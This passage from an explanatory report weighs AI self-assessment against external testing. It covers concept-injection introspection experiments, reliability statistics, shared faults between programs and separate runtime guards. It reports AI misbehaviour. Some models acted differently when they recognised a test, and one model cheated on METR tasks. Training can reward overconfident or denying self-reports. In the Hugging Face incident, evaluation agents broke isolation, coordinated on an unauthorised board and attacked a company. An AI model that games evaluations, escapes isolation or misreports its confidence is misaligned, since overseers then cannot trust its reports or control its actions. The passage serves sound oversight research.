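*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the labelling task doesn't require privileged access. If a label mostly depends on whether a sentence describes something immoral, a model can work it out by reading the sentence. The paper tests this with two controls. In one, the moral labels were shuffled before the direction was calculated, so the direction was arbitrary, and the models did little better than if they had always given the more common label. In the other, a simple classifier that saw only the representations of the input words, before the network had processed them together, matched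 or beat the model.

The first control has a weakness, because a random direction probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, and Li, Xiong and colleagues had already found such directions harder to report. The second control is more convincing because it shows that the text alone is enough to match the models' performance, although it can't show that the models solved the task this way.

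Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Llama 3-70B had to report how strongly it held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contained evidence for Rome. The model was right 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by changing a model's activations without changing the text. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations that "Tell me about bread" produces and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

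Lindsey tested 50 words this way. At the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

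Lindsey also checked some simpler explanations. Injections didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they weren't just making the model say yes to everything. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect it would be one way to do that. When Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported the injection in 18% of trials.

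In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting a random word didn't have the same effect. This suggests the model was using its earlier activations to answer. It also means that someone who alters those activations can make the model's self-report wrong.

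### Replications and rival explanations

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on Anthropic's models because the internals aren't public, so they used open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) studied how the ability works in smaller ones.

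| Study | Model | Detected the injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

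The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different strengths and layers. Lederman and Mahowald also left out incoherent replies.

Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injections comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also traced part of the mechanism. Some features of the network respond to an injection and suppress other features that would produce the answer "no".

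The last row of the table suggests that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise finds signs of an injection in the probabilities a model calculates, even when the model writes that it did not detect one.

Other researchers question what the models are detecting. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that early, strong injections seemed easy to detect, but attributes this entirely to a general shift in the model's preference between yes and no. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of such a general shift in their models, but found that injections could produce other false claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than this, so they think some of the detection is real.

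Qwen was much worse at saying what the injected thought was. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete words, and weren't related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up the content.

Singh and colleagues tested an even more basic ability, whether a model can distinguish altered activations from a state that is unusual for other reasons. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in exactly the trials where its activations had been altered, so Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart.

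Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, but they deny that it shows introspection in a stronger sense, in which the model represents its own states as states. A model could get many trials right without such a representation by following a simple rule, such as reporting tampering whenever its activations became unusually large. Lindsey also regards such a representation as necessary for introspective awareness, and he says his experiments offer only indirect evidence of one.

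### What can the early designs use?

Johnson's plan needs a system that can judge the uncertainty of its outputs and predict its own failures. The contract experiment suggests that even a weak signal can improve decisions once a model has learned from its results where to set the threshold. A designer who sets the threshold in advance may get it badly wrong. If a model typically estimates its chance of success at 85%, whatever its true success rate, a rule that calls in a human below 80% will seldom apply. The right threshold may also change during a task, as it would for the Sonnet models whose confidence rose on tasks they were about to fail.

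The metacognitive loop depends less on self-assessment because its expectations mostly concern things the host can measure, such as rewards, positions and deadlines. A programming agent could have a similar expectation, for example that the number of failing tests will drop within 20 tool calls. If the number didn't drop, the loop would raise an alarm even if the agent reported 95% confidence.

The injection experiments come closer to showing the loop's first step, an internal signal that something is unusual. The evidence for the second step is weaker, because the models often misidentified the concept and confused an injection with an odd prompt. The experiments also don't show that the signal responds to ordinary mistakes. A model that has learned a false fact may state it with activations that are normal for that model.

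## How does self-assessment compare with external testing?

External testing can measure how often a system fails, but only in conditions like those the testers tried. Self-assessment continues during use and can catch failures that no tester foresaw. But a self-monitor may share the fault it is supposed to catch, and measuring how many failures it misses requires external testing. Neither method can show that a system will almost never fail, so engineers of critical machines often add a separately built monitor with a simple fallback.

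### What does a clean test record prove?

A system can pass every test and still be faulty. If it fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is 0.3%. A system that failed more often than this would pass all 1,000 trials less than 5% of the time. The trials therefore can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in 500 uses. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

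How low the bound needs to be depends on the tolerable risk, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as the level of risk society accepts in a given context. A failure rate of 0.3% may be fine for a program that suggests films, but cars need a far lower one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the rate of fatal accidents on American roads as a little over 10 per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its makers would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident.

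Aircraft standards are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one.

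Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In one command and control program discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

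Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep working. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failures in time t₀, then

chance of no failure in a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

A tester who understands a system's design can conclude more from the same tests. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more without one. An aircraft maker can use this reasoning to justify the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying, and then use that year's record to justify the next. But the initial confidence comes from examining how the system works and why it should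 be safe. They consider this infeasible for machine learning because nobody understands in enough detail how trained networks operate.

A developer's good record is a weak substitute for testing. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. If the projects are comparable and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the ninth still has a one-in-ten chance of failing.

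### Failures outside the test conditions

The 3/n bound applies only if the trials resemble actual use. A company might test a customer-service model on 1,000 questions in English and find no errors, which gives a bound of 0.3%. If 2% of its customers write in Welsh and the model gets a fifth of their questions wrong, it fails on 0.4% of all questions, which is above that bound.

Testers can correct for a gap like this once they know about it, by sampling questions in the proportions that customers ask them. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that some gaps will always remain because a test set is finite, while the events that can happen in a physical environment are often unlimited. Conditions also change over time, and an adversary may look for inputs that the testers left out.

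In San Francisco, a Cruise taxi dragged a woman after another vehicle threw her under its wheels. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such a case. They add that unusual cases like this don't seem to run out as testers collect more of them.

Changes to the system cause a similar problem. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. A strict tester would therefore restart the count of failure-free operation after every update, which is hard when a developer changes a language model every few weeks.

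### Catching a failure before it does harm

The clearest advantage of self-assessment is that it works while the system is running. A test before release can keep a bad system out of use, but it can't stop an error that the system makes six months later. A self-monitor can prevent such an error if it flags the problem early enough and the system has a safe response. It also checks every use instead of a sample, though it misses failures that don't violate its expectations.

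Most of the work in external testing is often checking whether an answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than producing the answer. A self-monitor doesn't need the right answer, so it can run on millions of uses. However, it takes computing time and raises false alarms, which a busy system can generate faster than people can investigate them.

The absence of warnings from a monitor is weak evidence that a system is working correctly until testers have measured how many failures the monitor misses. This measurement requires failures, and reliable systems produce few. If a monitor catches 30 failures in a row, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on its miss rate. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would need about 30,000 uses with known answers to produce 30 failures. Testers can plant errors instead, but planted errors may be easier to detect than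 natural ones.

### When the monitor shares the fault

A monitor's value depends heavily on whether it fails in the same cases as the system it checks. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and an independent monitor misses a tenth of the failures, an undetected failure occurs once in 10,000 uses. If shared faults make the monitor miss half of the failures, the rate rises to once in 2,000.

The classic evidence on shared faults comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program for the same task, and the system takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, the vote is much more reliable than any one of them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to write a program that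 decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

The students produced 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests.

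The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. In this group, most programmers had underestimated their own program's reliability. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, this would have happened on only about 126.

Some pairs shared far more failures than this average suggests. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them, although it was right on 99.9% of the million cases. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once. Program 20 could not have supplied a correct output in any case where program 8 failed, but comparing their outputs might still have exposed some errors, because programs can fail on the same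 case in different ways.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying from one another. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even without shared misconceptions, simply because some inputs are harder than others. For example, two programs might each fail on 10% of hard inputs and never on easy ones. If a tenth of all inputs are hard, each program fails on 1% of inputs overall, so independence would predict that both fail on one input in 10,000. Even if their failures on hard inputs are unrelated, both fail on one in 1,000.

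Knight and Leveson cautioned that their programs were short and written by students, and that the result might not extend to other tasks. They concluded only that calculations based on independence overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by others confirmed the finding.

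Testing can show that two programs share faults, but it can't show that two very reliable programs don't. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours, but they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failures, so testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

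A language model's false beliefs can make it miss errors when it reviews its own work, just as they can when it writes its own tests. Using several copies of the model doesn't remove the false beliefs they share. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to be independent than when 27 students each wrote one.

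### A separate monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers can reduce shared faults by building a runtime monitor separately from the AI system and making it much simpler. Bloomfield and Rushby call this monitor a guard. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted area. Machine learning may plan the route, while a conventional navigation program checks the drone's position and a conventional guidance program takes over if the drone approaches the edge. The guard doesn't have to determine why the drone is leaving or whether the route was sensible.

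A guard needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals. Any disagreement turned the lights red, so the system didn't have to determine which program was right. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected the system, also without determining which was right, and the crew could still land by a backup procedure.

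This design also makes testing more useful. If the AI system fails once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails on one demand in 10,000, harm occurs once in 10 million hours, provided the failures are independent. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30,000 trials without a failure to support the guard's figure, which is feasible for a simple program. Supporting the combined figure by testing the whole system would take 30 million hours.

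Those 30,000 trials must resemble the situations in which the AI system fails, because that is when the guard has to work. For example, a guard that passes in clear weather may not work in the fog that made the AI system fail.

A separate guard can be difficult to build for a driverless car. To block a dangerous manoeuvre, the guard needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the main system's machine learning, it will miss anyone that system misses. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the guard its own sensors or simpler software, which might treat every object as an obstacle without identifying it. They accept that the two systems may still fail together, since some scenes are hard for any sensor.

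An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept reclassifying her, from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and never correctly predicted her path. A metacognitive loop with the expectation that an object's category should stay the same could have noted an anomaly seconds before the crash and then slowed the car without identifying the object.

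The guard itself needs external testing, for several reasons:

- It may miss dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at junctions.
- It may intervene needlessly. Hard braking for a cardboard box can cause a collision with the car behind.
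- The fallback may do harm, as it did when the Cruise taxi pulled over.
- It may change how the main system behaves. If a safe manoeuvre would trigger the emergency brake, the main system has to choose a worse one.

Nuclear plants use three layers of control to reduce needless interventions. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system acts only if both have failed. The limitation system doesn't have to be as reliable as the shutdown system, because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare.

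Engineers can also monitor smaller warnings. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Each car detects its own violations, which are anomalies in the Maryland group's sense, and engineers can look for patterns across the whole fleet. If one car has many violations, its sensors may be dirty, but if all the cars do, the design or the safety argument is probably wrong.

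Language models are harder to guard because they have so many uses. A model that only books travel can have a guard that blocks any payment over £500 until a person approves it. This would stop a £5,000 mistake whatever the model's reasoning, but not a £400 ticket to the wrong city. For a model that answers any question on any subject, nobody can write a complete list of what to block.

### What does the system gain from its answer?

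A language model's report about itself may depend on which reports its training rewarded. For instance, Macar and colleagues' results suggest that training can teach a model to deny things it can detect.

Rewards can also favour overconfidence. For example, developers might train a programming agent on whether users accept its work. If users accept 90% of the programs it describes as finished but only 50% of those it describes as doubtful, training will favour describing programs as finished, whether or not they work. This can happen even if the developers did not intend it and the agent has no plan to deceive.

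Developers can instead reward accurate confidence. One standard penalty is

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 60%, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. The lowest average penalty always comes from stating the true probability. But someone has to check the outcome to calculate the penalty, so training a system to report accurately depends on external testing. The method also breaks down if the report has other effects. If a system earns rewards only for tasks it keeps, and every task below 80% confidence goes to a person, stating 80% may pay better than stating 60%.

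Companies face a similar problem when they assess themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Those models could overrate or underrate Claude's part in the work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its product looks. If the rating errors stayed the same from month to month, the rise could still be real even if the 26% is wrong. Independent experts could estimate the share to within about 6 percentage points by rating a random sample of only 200 tasks, although they might disagree about what counts as leading.

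### Tests that a model recognises

The results of external testing apply to ordinary use only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A language model may find clues in the prompt that it is being tested and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, so a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is.

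If a model recognises 20.6% of tests as tests, the effect on the results may be modest. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Testers will then observe misbehaviour in about 4% of cases. If it recognises 90% of the tests, they will observe it in 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

Passing every test is also weaker evidence if the model recognises some of them as tests. If it recognises 900 of 1,000, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is then about 3%, not 0.3%. Testers can't make this correction exactly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. More realistic tests help, and so do records of ordinary use, which involve no tests. But these records rarely include correct answers, so someone has to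 judge the model's responses.

A model can also exploit a test's scoring. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Such a wide range can come from how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It completes three properly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, which puts the time horizon below 50 hours. Counting it as success gives 70%, which puts the horizon above 50 hours. A user who needs finished work should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what the model could do may not want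 to assume that it was incapable of the tasks on which it cheated. The result of an external test can therefore still depend on a judgement about how to count cheating, which the test itself can't settle.

### What outsiders established about the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

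In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The message counts are firmer evidence than the conclusion about motive, because investigators can count messages in a record but have to infer an aim from what the agents did and wrote. METR's use of "seemed" reflects this uncertainty.

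The attack also shows that an evaluation can be dangerous if its safeguards fail. The testers relied on the agents being isolated, and a monitor could have checked that they were. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so even a very simple program with access to the board would have had tens of thousands of chances to raise an alarm. It would not have needed to understand the messages or ask the agents what they were doing.

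### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and it depends on records the developer has kept and is willing to share. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

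Embedded evaluators could see a model during training, before anyone outside the company can use it. They could also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the company's ordinary work, which would help show whether it acts differently when it recognises a test. But if the company chooses them, pays them and decides what they may publish, they have reasons to avoid unwelcome findings. They would be more credible if they could publish without permission and the company couldn't dismiss them for it.

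On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company can drop an audit without breaking the law.

Aviation has stronger arrangements. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a legal and ethical framework in which airlines promptly report all incidents and accidents, and investigators examine them without trying to assign blame. The American regulator can order repairs and even ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Learning from incidents works best when early failures are minor, and may come too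 late for a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

### Which questions can each method answer?

| Question | Self-assessment | External testing | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail in known conditions? | Gives an estimate that may be badly calibrated | Gives a measured rate, or an upper bound of about 3/n after n clean trials | Use test results to correct the system's stated confidence |
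| Is this particular answer wrong? | Can flag it at once, with misses and false alarms | Can tell only if someone checks the answer | Use tests to set the threshold for an alarm |
| Have conditions changed since the tests? | Can notice if the change affects something it monitors | Can't tell until someone tests again | Let alarms prompt new tests |
| How many failures does the monitor miss? | Can't tell | Can measure this if it has enough failures with known answers | Test the monitor on the system's real failures as well as planted ones |
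| Can the system stop before it does harm? | Yes, if the alarm is early and the fallback is safe | Can prevent release, but can't intervene during use | Add a separate monitor, then test the monitor and the fallback |
| Does the system behave the same way outside tests? | A self-report is weak evidence, because training may have shaped it | Can show this only if the system doesn't recognise the tests | Have outsiders compare test results with records of ordinary use |
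| What caused an incident? | Can supply records and an account that may be wrong | Investigators can establish much of what happened if they have access | Keep records that the system can't alter, and let outsiders examine them |
| Will the system fail less than once in a billion hours? | Can't show this | Can't show this by testing alone | Analyse the design where possible, and rely on a simple fallback that engineers understand |
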